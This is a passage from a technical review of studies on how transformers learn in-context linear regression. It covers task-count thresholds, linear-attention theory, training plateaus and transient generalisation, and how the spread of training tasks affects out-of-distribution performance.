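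### Dimension, size and regularisation

The number of pretraining tasks needed to have one near every typical task grows exponentially with the input dimension. If the number of pretraining tasks stays fixed as the dimension grows, the memorising predictor gets steadily worse on new tasks.

The transformer's threshold grew much more slowly. Raventós and colleagues used a larger model (12 layers, 256-dimensional embeddings) on problems with 8, 16 and 32 input dimensions, keeping the prompt length at twice the number of dimensions and the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, the transformer was about equally close to ridge regression at all three dimensions, while the memorising predictor got further from it as the dimension rose. Three dimensions are not many for inferring a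 linear trend, but an exponential increase would have been clear.

Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, so it needed more tasks before extra data pushed it towards generalising. This makes sense if learning the list of tasks competes with learning regression, because a larger network has more room for the list. Widening the base model made no difference, and Raventós and colleagues suspect that it was already large enough for capacity not to matter.

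Weight decay steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the base model's threshold. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may have weaker, hidden effects of the same kind, which would explain why a threshold exists even without weight decay.

A lower threshold doesn't mean a better model, though. Past the threshold, models with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely than models with less, and the small model matched it less closely than the base model. For accurate predictions on new tasks, adding pretraining tasks would work better than shrinking the network.

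### Why "non-Bayesian"

The title of the paper can mislead, because ridge regression, which the model above the threshold closely matches, is itself a Bayesian method.

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian in a narrower sense, *with respect to the training tasks*. In the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, the prior is the pretraining distribution, which here is the list of training tasks, so a model that followed the account would be the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, the transformer does worse than that predictor on listed tasks and much better on new ones, and the difference between the two persists with more data. The transformer behaves as if its prior were the normal distribution that generated the list, although it was trained only on tasks from the list. Raventós and colleagues conclude that inference from the pretraining distribution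 can't fully explain in-context learning.

This seems right, but it doesn't explain where the normal prior comes from. Wurgaft and colleagues have since proposed a Bayesian explanation at a higher level, in which training itself weights the two predictors against each other.

Below the threshold, training on more data from the same tasks made the models worse at new ones. Raventós and colleagues infer that data for in-context learning must become more varied as well as larger, though they admit that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

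### An exact theory for a simpler model

Experiments can locate a threshold but don't explain why it should grow in proportion to the number of inputs. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives this scaling for a single layer of linear attention, simplified so that its error can be calculated.

Apart from one extra term, their model predicts in three steps. It averages the products yᵢxᵢ over the examples to get a rough estimate of w, multiplies that estimate by a matrix learned in pretraining, and takes the dot product of the result with the query. For d-dimensional inputs, the matrix has d² entries, which are essentially all that training can adjust.

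Lu and colleagues let every quantity grow together and hold three ratios fixed:

- α = ℓ/d, the number of examples in a prompt relative to the number of inputs.
- κ = k/d, the number of distinct training tasks relative to the number of inputs. (Their k is the M of Raventós and colleagues.)
- τ = n/d², the number of training prompts relative to the number of entries in the matrix.

They then measure how much a model depends on its list by its error on new tasks minus its error on listed ones. Ridge regression makes no use of a list, so its gap is zero. For linear attention with very long prompts, very many training prompts and no noise, the gap becomes

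$$e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{listed}}=\begin{cases}1-\kappa & \text{if }\kappa<1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }\kappa>1\end{cases}$$

With half as many tasks as inputs, the gap is 0.5, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The gap closes once there are as many tasks as inputs (κ = 1). Noise widens the gap below that point but doesn't change where it closes.

The formula has a geometric explanation. With 50 training tasks and 100 input dimensions, the 50 weight vectors lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. Any part of the rough estimate outside that subspace is error in every training prompt, so the best matrix removes it. A new weight vector has, on average, half its squared length outside the subspace, and the model discards that part. Once there are 100 tasks, their weight vectors span the whole space.

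The corner at κ = 1 is sharp only in the idealised limit. With prompts of ordinary length, the gap starts to fall steeply around κ = 1 and then shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. The memorising predictor's gap shrinks so slowly that reducing it to a given level takes a number of tasks exponential in d.

The number of training prompts, n, has a separate effect on error. Error on both new and listed tasks peaks sharply when n is close to d², where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training prompt exactly. Lu and colleagues found similar peaks in ordinary transformers with softmax attention, and the largest number of prompts those models could fit perfectly grew roughly as the square of the number of inputs.

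One task per input is far fewer than the 2,000 that Raventós and colleagues found. This is partly because the two numbers measure different things. The theory gives the point where performance on new tasks catches up with performance on listed ones, whereas the experiment located the point where the effect of additional data changes. But the models behaved differently too. Lu and colleagues also trained a two-block softmax transformer with 20, 40 and 80 inputs, and its gap between new and listed tasks closed at somewhat fewer tasks than inputs. The base model of Raventós and colleagues had 8 inputs and was still memorising at 64 tasks.

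The results most likely differ because the networks had different opportunities to memorise. With 80 inputs and 80 tasks, Lu and colleagues' transformer trained on a fixed set of 64,000 prompts, or 800 per task. The base model was a much bigger network and had two million fresh prompts per task at 64 tasks. The number of tasks needed per input is therefore probably not universal, even for linear regression. In both studies, though, the required number of tasks grows roughly linearly with the number of inputs.

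Lu and colleagues note that parts of their derivation rest on plausible but unproved steps, which they support with simulations. Their model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts until it fits them, whereas large language models see most of their data once. Their training and test tasks also come from the same distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to test tasks from other distributions in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, and found that adding training tasks can increase the error.

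### How many tasks are enough

In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) instead sought a guarantee that a given number of tasks suffices. Their model is also a single layer of linear attention, which amounts to one step of gradient descent with a learned d × d matrix in place of the usual step size. It trains on one prompt from each of T tasks, in a single pass.

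They compare the trained model with the best possible matrix and prove that its excess error is at most a constant times

$$\text{(error left over from the starting point)}\;+\;\mathbb{E}[y^2]\;\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\,\log T}{T}$$

The first term shrinks as training proceeds. The second comes from training on T tasks rather than infinitely many. D_eff, the effective dimension, counts how many entries of the matrix the data can noticeably influence. It is at most d², which it reaches when the inputs vary equally in all directions and T is large. When most of the variation is in a few directions, D_eff can be far smaller, and then the required number of tasks hardly depends on d.

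Simulations with 100 input variables and 200 examples per prompt agreed with this. The variance of the inputs halved from each direction to the next or, in a second version, fell as the inverse square of the direction's rank. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000, the error fell towards that of ridge regression. With 100,000 tasks, the error was similar for 10 and 100 input variables. Wu and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on 20 input variables, with 64 prompts per task, and its error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew.

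A worst case of d² tasks is consistent with the d tasks of Lu and colleagues. When each task comes with a single prompt, the number of tasks equals the number of prompts, and Lu and colleagues also need about d² prompts. They counted tasks and prompts separately and found that those d² prompts can come from about d tasks. The bound of Wu and colleagues is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that fewer tasks would fail.

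Training on more tasks would not make the attention layer match ridge regression at every prompt length. Ridge regression computes its correction from the inputs in each prompt, while the attention layer applies the same matrix to every prompt, even though the ideal matrix depends on how many examples the prompt contains. Wu and colleagues prove that the model is close to optimal when test prompts are about as long as training prompts. On much shorter prompts, it can do much worse than ridge regression. If the variance of the inputs along each direction falls with the square of that direction's rank, the model's error exceeds that of ridge regression by a factor that grows like √(N/m), where N is the training length and m the test length.

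Neither theory covers a model that can either memorise its pretraining tasks or learn regression, as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues could. The memorising predictor weights each task by an exponential of its error, and one layer of linear attention can't compute such weights. Since that model can't memorise the tasks, it needs only enough of them to cover every direction. The theories therefore explain well how few tasks a model needs to learn regression, but not why a transformer that could memorise all the tasks would learn regression instead.

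## How behaviour changes during training

The rule a transformer uses depends on how long it has trained as well as on the number of training tasks. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, models trained on few tasks came close to ridge regression before moving towards the memorising predictor. In a typical run, the error barely changes for a long time, then drops suddenly as the model begins to apply a general rule to its examples. In some settings, the model later loses that rule and relies on memorised tasks instead.

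### The plateau

The model learns something during the plateau, but very little from the examples in the prompt. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on mixtures of function classes, using prompts of 120 pairs. During the plateau, the outputs closely matched the best prediction possible without identifying the particular function behind the prompt. For example, if the weights of the linear functions in training average −0.5, the model uses the examples to identify the function as linear, then predicts as if every weight were −0.5. If the weights average zero, it predicts zero for every linear function.

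Kim and colleagues found that a mixture of function classes takes less time to learn than a single class, although one would expect it to take longer. They trained on combinations of six classes, all with 10 inputs, and recorded how many steps the model took to leave the plateau. In the "hidden pair" class below, every input coordinate is +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two coordinates that the model has to identify.

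| Classes trained together | Linear | Quadratic | Sparse linear | Hidden pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | 33,800 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 17,500 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 5,300 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

Each entry is an average over the combinations of that size that include the class. The number of prompts per step stayed the same, so with six classes only a sixth of the prompts were linear. The mixed model therefore left the plateau after roughly a hundredth as many linear prompts as the model trained only on linear ones.

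Kim and colleagues suggest that the classes share some structure, that this structure is the hard part to learn, and that training on several forms of it makes it easier to learn. To test this, they trained a model on one class until it left the plateau, then switched it to another class. The second plateau was much shorter than usual.

The shared structure has not yet been identified. An obvious candidate is the *induction head*, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. Kim and colleagues first trained models on a retrieval problem that this circuit solves and then moved them to the other classes, but this training did not shorten the plateaus much. Mixing also doesn't always help every class. When they added a problem based on random automata, the other classes' plateaus became shorter but its own did not.

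Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived the effect in a single layer of linear attention. They replaced the function classes with families of linear tasks whose weight vectors vary only in certain directions. For example, one family might use coordinates 1 to 9 and another coordinates 4 to 12, so they share six. They compared these families with a single family that uses all twelve coordinates and has the same total variance.

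When trained on the two families, the model first learns the shared directions, which takes most of the training time, and then quickly learns the rest. Convergence time depends largely on the number of shared directions, so Kwon and colleagues attribute the plateau to learning them. Part of the speed-up probably comes from how the variance is distributed. In the example, each shared coordinate has a variance of 1/9, compared with 1/12 in the single family, which gives training a stronger initial signal.

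This supports Kim and colleagues' hypothesis in a case where "shared structure" has an exact meaning. It doesn't show what a linear function and a product of two hidden coordinates have in common.

Garg and colleagues' curriculum starts with only five nonzero coordinates, so it also gets the model past the plateau on an easier problem. With 20 inputs, the curriculum made little difference to the final result, but with 50, training barely progressed without it. A model that can already do regression on five coordinates presumably has less to learn when a sixth is added, much like the models that Kim and colleagues moved from one class to another.

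### The sudden drop

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain why the plateau ends so abruptly. Their tasks are Markov chains instead of regression problems. Each chain moves randomly between ten states, with its own probabilities for the next state given the current one. A two-layer transformer predicts each next state from the sequence so far.

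On the plateau, the model predicts from how often each state has occurred, ignoring the current one. After the drop, it uses an induction head to average over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This takes two steps:

1. The first attention layer copies each state into the position after it, so that every position carries a record of its predecessor.
2. The second layer looks for positions whose recorded predecessor matches the current state and reads off the states found there.

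Neither step is of much use without the other. To study how they form together, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a version with only a few parameters, including one for the strength of each step. Near the start of training, the reduction in loss depends mainly on the product of these two strengths. When both are close to zero, increasing either one alone achieves almost nothing, so the loss is nearly flat.

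Learning starts from two weak statistical biases. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it just left, which favours some attention to the previous state. A state that often follows the current one also tends to have slightly more occurrences of the current state before it, which favours some matching. Once the attention to the previous state and the matching are both strong enough, attention sharpens quickly and the loss drops abruptly.

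Both biases get weaker as sequences get longer. For plain gradient descent on the final prediction of a sequence of length N, the time to the drop grows in proportion to N/log N. Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states would therefore make the plateau about 3.2 times as long. Experiments agreed with this scaling. When Gibson and colleagues removed the first bias by resampling a single state in each sequence, attention to the previous state grew with the square of time rather than linearly, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't cover the more sophisticated optimisers that researchers generally use for these models.

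### A general rule that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model can lose a general rule after learning it, even while its training loss is still falling.

Singh and colleagues trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled images. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes. To find out which it did, the researchers tested it on prompts with two classes whose labels they had reassigned at random. Only a model that uses the labels in the prompt can score above 50% on these prompts.

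Accuracy on this test rose and then declined over a run of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same setup missed the decline because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

Several changes to the data or the model affected how fast the ability faded:

- More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline. More images per class made the decline steeper.
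- When some classes were moderately more common than others, the peak came much later. With a very uneven distribution, in-context learning never appeared.
- Wider embeddings slowed the decline, but extra layers had no consistent effect.
- A moderate L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, seemed to prevent the decline altogether on the timescales tested. A penalty that was too strong brought it back.

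The penalty helped when applied to the feedforward layers (which process each position separately) or to the network that encodes the images, but not when applied only to the attention layers. One would expect the memorised labels to be stored in the feedforward layers and the image encoder, so Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorised labels for room in the network.

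"Memorising" means something different here than in regression. The image model that has memorised its labels no longer needs the examples, but the memorising predictor for linear functions still uses them to identify which listed task it has been given. The pattern over training is similar in regression, though. Panwar and colleagues noticed it, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied it in detail with a two-layer transformer, linear functions of eight inputs and prompts of 16 examples.

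With 16 to 128 training tasks, the models' error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. With 182 or 256 tasks, the final error was between the two. With 362 or more, the error fell to the level of ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

### Loss against complexity

If memorising gives a lower training loss, why does the model learn ridge regression first? Carroll and colleagues propose that simplicity matters more early in training and accuracy matters more later. They borrow the idea from Bayesian statistics, where, to a first approximation, the preferred solution after n training samples is the one with the smallest value of

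$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n$$

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a kind of effective parameter count that excludes redundant parameters. Because n grows faster than log n, a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity. If ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the memorising predictor and a λ that is 20 lower, ridge regression is favoured until about 20,000 samples. The loss gap shrinks as more tasks are added to the list, and halving the gap to 0.005 delays the switch to about 43,000 samples.

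The formula is only an analogy for training, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues checked its complexity term, λ, by estimating it for their finished models. The estimated complexity of the memorising models rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where ridge regression began to appear temporarily during training. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because those models had only partly learned the memorising predictor.

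Wurgaft and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. They tested it in three settings, each with its own memorising and generalising predictor:

- *Balls and urns.* Every task is an urn with its own proportions of differently coloured balls, and the model predicts the next draw. The memorising predictor compares the draws with the urns used in training. The generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far, adding one to each count.
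- *Linear regression.* The two predictors are the ones that Raventós and colleagues used.
- *Classification.* The prompt contains noisy items with labels, and the query is another noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor looks the query up in the list of training items and ignores the prompt. The generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the prompt.

In the formula, a transformer's prediction is a blend, p times the memorising prediction plus (1 − p) times the generalising one. The proportion p depends on the log-odds η in favour of memorising:

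$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta(N,D)=\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of training steps and D the number of training tasks.
- ΔL(D) is the loss gap, the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's.
- ΔK(D)^β is the complexity gap. It is shorthand for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each one by compressing the predictor's code and data and measuring the size of the result.
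- β sets how strongly that size counts against a predictor.
- α sets how slowly evidence from training builds up. At α = 0, each step adds the same amount, and with a larger α the later steps add less and less.
- γ scales the loss term.

At the start of training, N is small, so the complexity gap outweighs the loss term and p is close to 0. As N grows, the loss term becomes the larger of the two and the model moves towards memorising. Adding tasks delays this shift because a longer list of tasks is more complex to store and reduces the memorising predictor's advantage in loss.

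The crossover comes when η = 0, so that both predictors have equal weight:

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

When α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If a longer list doubles the complexity gap and halves the loss gap, the expression in the brackets becomes four times as large and the crossover comes 16 times as late. A model that would have started to favour memorising after 10,000 steps then does so after 160,000, so an experimenter who stops at 100,000 would wrongly conclude that it generalises permanently.

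The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to part of a set of 11 training runs, each with a different number of tasks, then used the formula to predict outputs across the whole set. They did this for 72 combinations of setting, prompt length, dimension and network width, refitting the parameters each time. In linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs (mean R² = 0.97).

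The formula's fit is impressive for so few parameters, but it needed a correction in three classification conditions. The compressed sizes there did not reflect how easily transformers memorise a few items, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Some runs also levelled off before they had fully memorised their tasks, which the formula doesn't allow. Gradually lowering the learning rate could make these runs match the formula, but this was sensitive to details such as the number of warm-up steps.

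Models with wider feedforward layers memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, as if the penalty on complexity were weaker in larger networks. Singh and colleagues found that wider models kept in-context learning for longer, but they widened the embeddings, which carry information between all the layers. Wider feedforward layers mainly add room for memorised tasks, while wider embeddings may also reduce the competition between the two solutions.

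### Whether every model eventually memorises

Raventós and colleagues found that above a threshold number of tasks, more training data moves the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say their results refute this, because they see a slow drift towards memorising even at high task diversity.

The two groups measured different things. Raventós and colleagues looked at the distance between the model's predictions and those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance, which compares the distances to both predictors and runs from 0 (identical to the generalising predictor) to 1 (identical to the memorising one):

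$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d_{\text{gen}}-d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right)$$

Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart. Early in training, the model is 0.30 from ridge regression and 0.90 from the memorising predictor. Later, it is 0.25 and 0.80 away. The model has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.20 to 0.225 because it approached the memorising predictor faster. Wurgaft and colleagues report this pattern for runs with 256 and 512 tasks.

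These runs don't contradict what Raventós and colleagues measured, but they weaken the conclusion that such a model moves only toward ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues think the distance to ridge regression would probably start to grow with more training, as it does with 64 tasks, but their runs stopped at 100,000 steps, before that happened. Their high-diversity examples also have far fewer tasks than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found, which were above 2,000 even for the smaller model. However, thresholds vary with the network and the training setup.

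The theory of Carroll and colleagues also implies that models should always stop behaving like ridge regression eventually, but their models trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of this. They suggest that these models may have had too little capacity, trained for too short a time or lost their ability to change, but they leave the question open.

### A race and a capacity limit

Another explanation emphasises how quickly a network learns to memorise compared with how quickly it learns to generalise. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a small network with one attention layer on a classification problem in which the prompt always contained an exact copy of the query. The network could copy the label of that item or memorise the labels of all its training items. It memorised when there were fewer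 than about 10,000 training items and learned to copy when there were more.

Nguyen and Reddy then split the network into two parts whose outputs are added, a feedforward part that memorises labels and an attention part that copies them. In this version, the copying part learns at a rate proportional to the probability that the feedforward part assigns to the wrong label. That probability starts at about one half and falls towards zero as the feedforward part memorises the labels. If it finishes memorising before the attention part has learned to copy, the attention part stops learning. Memorising takes longer when there are more items, so above some number of items the network learns to copy first.

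This argument does not require the network to run out of memory, and the network can keep memorising slowly after it has learned to copy. When Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention weights more strongly than the rest, in-context learning later faded. This fits with experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which penalising the feedforward layers preserved in-context learning.

Gibson and colleagues find two thresholds in the number of training chains in their Markov chain experiments, so both speed and capacity can play a part. Below about 94 chains, the transformer goes straight from the plateau to memorising. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it generalises first and memorises later. Above that, they expect it to generalise indefinitely.

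There is strong evidence that a race between learning the induction head and memorising the chains sets the lower threshold. With 94 chains, 64 runs differed only in their random seed, yet some generalised early and the rest never did. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

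The memorising network, unlike an induction head, averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector, which identifies the chain. A later feedforward layer uses this vector and the current state to make a prediction. Gibson and colleagues took the vector from one sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

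They believe the upper threshold depends on how many chains this circuit can store. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs barely changed it.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. The time a model spends generalising before it memorises grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, a model trained on 5,250 chains would generalise for about four times as long as one trained on 3,500, and a model trained on 7,000 would never switch to memorising. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that models memorise, gives about 5,000.

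Under the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, a network can also keep the general rule permanently, but only if the loss gap becomes so small that the crossover time approaches infinity. Over a limited range of task counts, a crossover time that rises steeply may look much the same as one that becomes infinite at a definite number of tasks. A network of fixed size can't store an unlimited list of tasks, so memorising very likely has a limit, but nobody has yet shown where it lies for regression.

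### Whether this is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above their threshold non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for a prior that consists of the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues respond by asking which assumptions would make it Bayesian. Their account has two levels of inference. Within a prompt, each predictor applies Bayes' rule to the examples. During training, the network weights the two predictors using a prior that favours the simpler one. On this view, it is rational for a model to use ridge regression despite its higher training loss, because the data have not yet outweighed the prior.

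Much of this disagreement is about wording, since both sides accept that the model departs from the best predictor for its training tasks. But the second level also explains why the model departs from it and predicts how long the departure will last.

The second level is only loosely Bayesian, however. An ideal Bayesian learner would count every training sample in full, which corresponds to α = 0. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α from the formula, it predicted that models would memorise much too early, so real transformers use the evidence far less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian learner would. The formula also gives only one value of p for each combination of training steps and tasks, so it cannot explain why some of Gibson and colleagues' runs ended in opposite ways on the same data.

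The account also takes the two predictors as given. It explains how a preference for simplicity could lead the network to use ridge regression rather than the memorising predictor for a time. Many other simple rules would also fit the training tasks imperfectly, and the formula doesn't explain why the network learns the one that matches the distribution those tasks came from.

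## How widely the training tasks are spread

Two lists of 10,000 weight vectors can make very different training data if the vectors on one list point in every direction and those on the other are slight variations on a single vector. Raventós and colleagues counted the training tasks, which doesn't capture this difference. It didn't affect their results, because they drew the new tasks in their tests from the same distribution as the training tasks. But if a model is given a task from a region that training left out, the coverage of the training tasks matters as well as their number.

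### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) controlled coverage with a single angle. All their weight vectors have length 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere, usually in 10 dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap, the set of points within that angle of a fixed pole. An angle of 15° gives a small patch, 90° a hemisphere and 180° the whole sphere. The test tasks come from bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole, up to the opposite side.

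They trained 12 transformers, one for each angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt had 50 noiseless examples, and every training prompt used a new weight vector, so there was no fixed list of vectors to memorise.

Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well for new tasks inside the cap and badly for tasks outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low, nearly equal errors in every band, although their training left out the tasks around the opposite pole. When the outputs included noise with a variance of 0.25, this change occurred at a cap width of about 135°. Both figures are approximate because the widths were tested in steps of 15°.

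The 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of the surface in 10 dimensions lies near the equator. These models therefore generalized to only the remaining 6% or so, but parts of that region are far in angle from any training task. The opposite pole is 60° from the nearest one, and predicting with that task would be no better there than always answering zero.

The threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of inputs, even with only three, where a 120° cap covers just 75% of the sphere. The share of the sphere covered therefore can't determine the threshold. Depth made no difference either, as the threshold was about the same in models with two, three and 10 layers.

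The threshold angle did depend on the type of function. It was about 135° for yes-or-no labels that depend on the sign of w·x. For small ReLU networks with 12 parameters, it was about 60° when all the parameters formed one vector on a sphere, and about 135° when each layer's parameters formed a vector on a separate sphere. This kind of transition may still be common.

Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of training tasks as well. They trained four sets of 120 models, 480 in all, combining the 12 angles with lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks. There were three outcomes:

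- With short lists, the model failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With long lists from a narrow cap, it succeeded inside the cap and failed outside.
- With long lists from a wide cap, it succeeded everywhere.

Success meant an error below 1% of the largest possible error. For tasks on the far side of the sphere, this threshold is a squared error of 0.04, on the usual scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

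The angle a model needs to succeed on the far side depends on how many tasks it trains on, as shown by the diagonal boundary for success on a chart of angle against number of tasks. But a large number of tasks can't make up for a narrow cap. The narrow-cap models in the first experiment had a new task in every prompt and still failed outside their caps. Models trained on a few tasks spread over a wide cap did poorly even inside it, probably because the tasks were too far apart.

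### Going beyond the prior

The best predictor for tasks from a cap could not do what the wide-cap transformers did. Its prior gives every weight vector outside the cap a probability of zero, so no number of examples can lead it there. Given a task from outside, it settles on the vector in the cap that comes closest to fitting the examples. (If the examples contain no noise at all, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because nothing in the cap fits them.)

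Goddard and colleagues used the error of that closest vector as a benchmark for tasks at least 175° from the pole. By this standard, models trained on caps of 45° or more already generalised to some extent beyond their caps. The evidence is weak for the narrower caps, where the benchmark error is so high (about 3.3 for a 45° cap and 1.8 for a hemisphere) that a model could beat it by always answering zero. For a 120° cap the benchmark error is about 0.85, so the transformer's low error there shows that it has learned something more general than the best rule for its training tasks.

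Raventós and colleagues found the same kind of departure with long lists of tasks. In both cases the transformer behaves as if its prior were broader than its training distribution. Goddard and colleagues do not establish which prior would reproduce their models' behaviour.

Learning where a wide cap ends may barely reduce the training loss, since knowing that w lies in a 120° cap rules out only 6% of the sphere in 10 dimensions. But this can't be the whole explanation. In higher dimensions, a cap only slightly larger than a hemisphere covers almost the whole sphere, so the threshold should move towards 90°, and it didn't in the experiments.

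Training time could also matter, since models in other experiments lost general rules late in training. Goddard and colleagues trained their models for 58,000 steps and report that all of them had converged, but they didn't study how the ability to generalise develops or whether it would last.

Narrow training also helps on short prompts, where the specialised models beat ordinary least squares inside their own caps. When w lies in the 15° cap, ignoring the examples and predicting with the cap's average vector gives an expected error of about 0.055. Least squares needs 10 examples to do better. On long prompts, the 15° model did worse than least squares. The wide-cap models performed much like least squares, though their error didn't reach exactly zero after 10 examples.

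Specialisation also seems to happen in stages. Early in training, a model trained on tasks from a 45° cap had about the same loss as another model that received only each input's component along the pole. The first model learned to use the other directions later.

### How linear attention weights each direction

A single layer of linear attention makes it possible to calculate how the spread of the training tasks affects the trained model. Let c be the layer's rough estimate of the weight vector, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, and let A be the learned matrix that multiplies c before the dot product with the query. (This calculation leaves out the layer's one extra term.)

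Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the prompt has n examples and the noise variance is σ². For a given w, the rough estimate is right on average, but it varies from prompt to prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid w]=w,\qquad \mathbb{E}[cc^\top\mid w]=\frac{n+1}{n}\,ww^\top+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2}{n}\,I$$

The query is also standard normal, so the expected squared error, apart from the noise in the answer itself, is the average of ‖w − Ac‖². Setting its derivative with respect to A to zero gives A·E[ccᵀ] = E[wcᵀ]. Let Σ = E[wwᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the training tasks, which records how large their components are, on average, in each direction. Then

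$$A=\Sigma\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\sigma^2}{n}\,I\right)^{-1}$$

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as Σ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it multiplies the rough estimate by

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{\frac{n+1}{n}\,\lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\sigma^2}{n}}$$

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for normally distributed tasks. Here a(λ) is the share of the true weight that the model recovers, on average, in that direction. If the training tasks have no component there, λ is zero and the model recovers nothing. If their component is small, the model discards most of what it measures there as sampling error.

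For the caps of Goddard and colleagues, with 10 inputs, 50 examples and no noise, the formula gives these values:

| Training cap | Share recovered along the pole | Share recovered at right angles | Error along the pole | Error at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 45° | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 90° | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 180° | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

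Narrow training lowers the error near the pole and raises it elsewhere, much as it does in the transformers. Longer prompts in both training and testing would help by making the rough estimate more reliable. With a 15° cap, the share recovered at right angles rises from 0.23 to 0.75 with 500 examples and to 0.97 with 5,000. The share stays at zero for any direction absent from training.

The last two rows are identical because the formula depends only on squares and products of the weights, which don't change when w becomes −w. Training on the other hemisphere as well therefore adds no information. For the same reason, a linear model trained on a 15° cap does just as well around the opposite pole, where a transformer trained on that cap fails. The calculation explains why a model discounts directions that were weak in training. It doesn't explain why transformers need a cap of 120°, because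 the linear model can't learn which side of the sphere its tasks come from, as a transformer can.

### Directions missing from training

Kwon and colleagues studied what happens when training leaves out whole directions. In their experiments the weight vectors had 20 coordinates, but the training vectors lay almost entirely in a five-dimensional subspace. The test vectors came from another five-dimensional subspace, tilted away from the first by an angle θ. With very long prompts, the error of linear attention approaches

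$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

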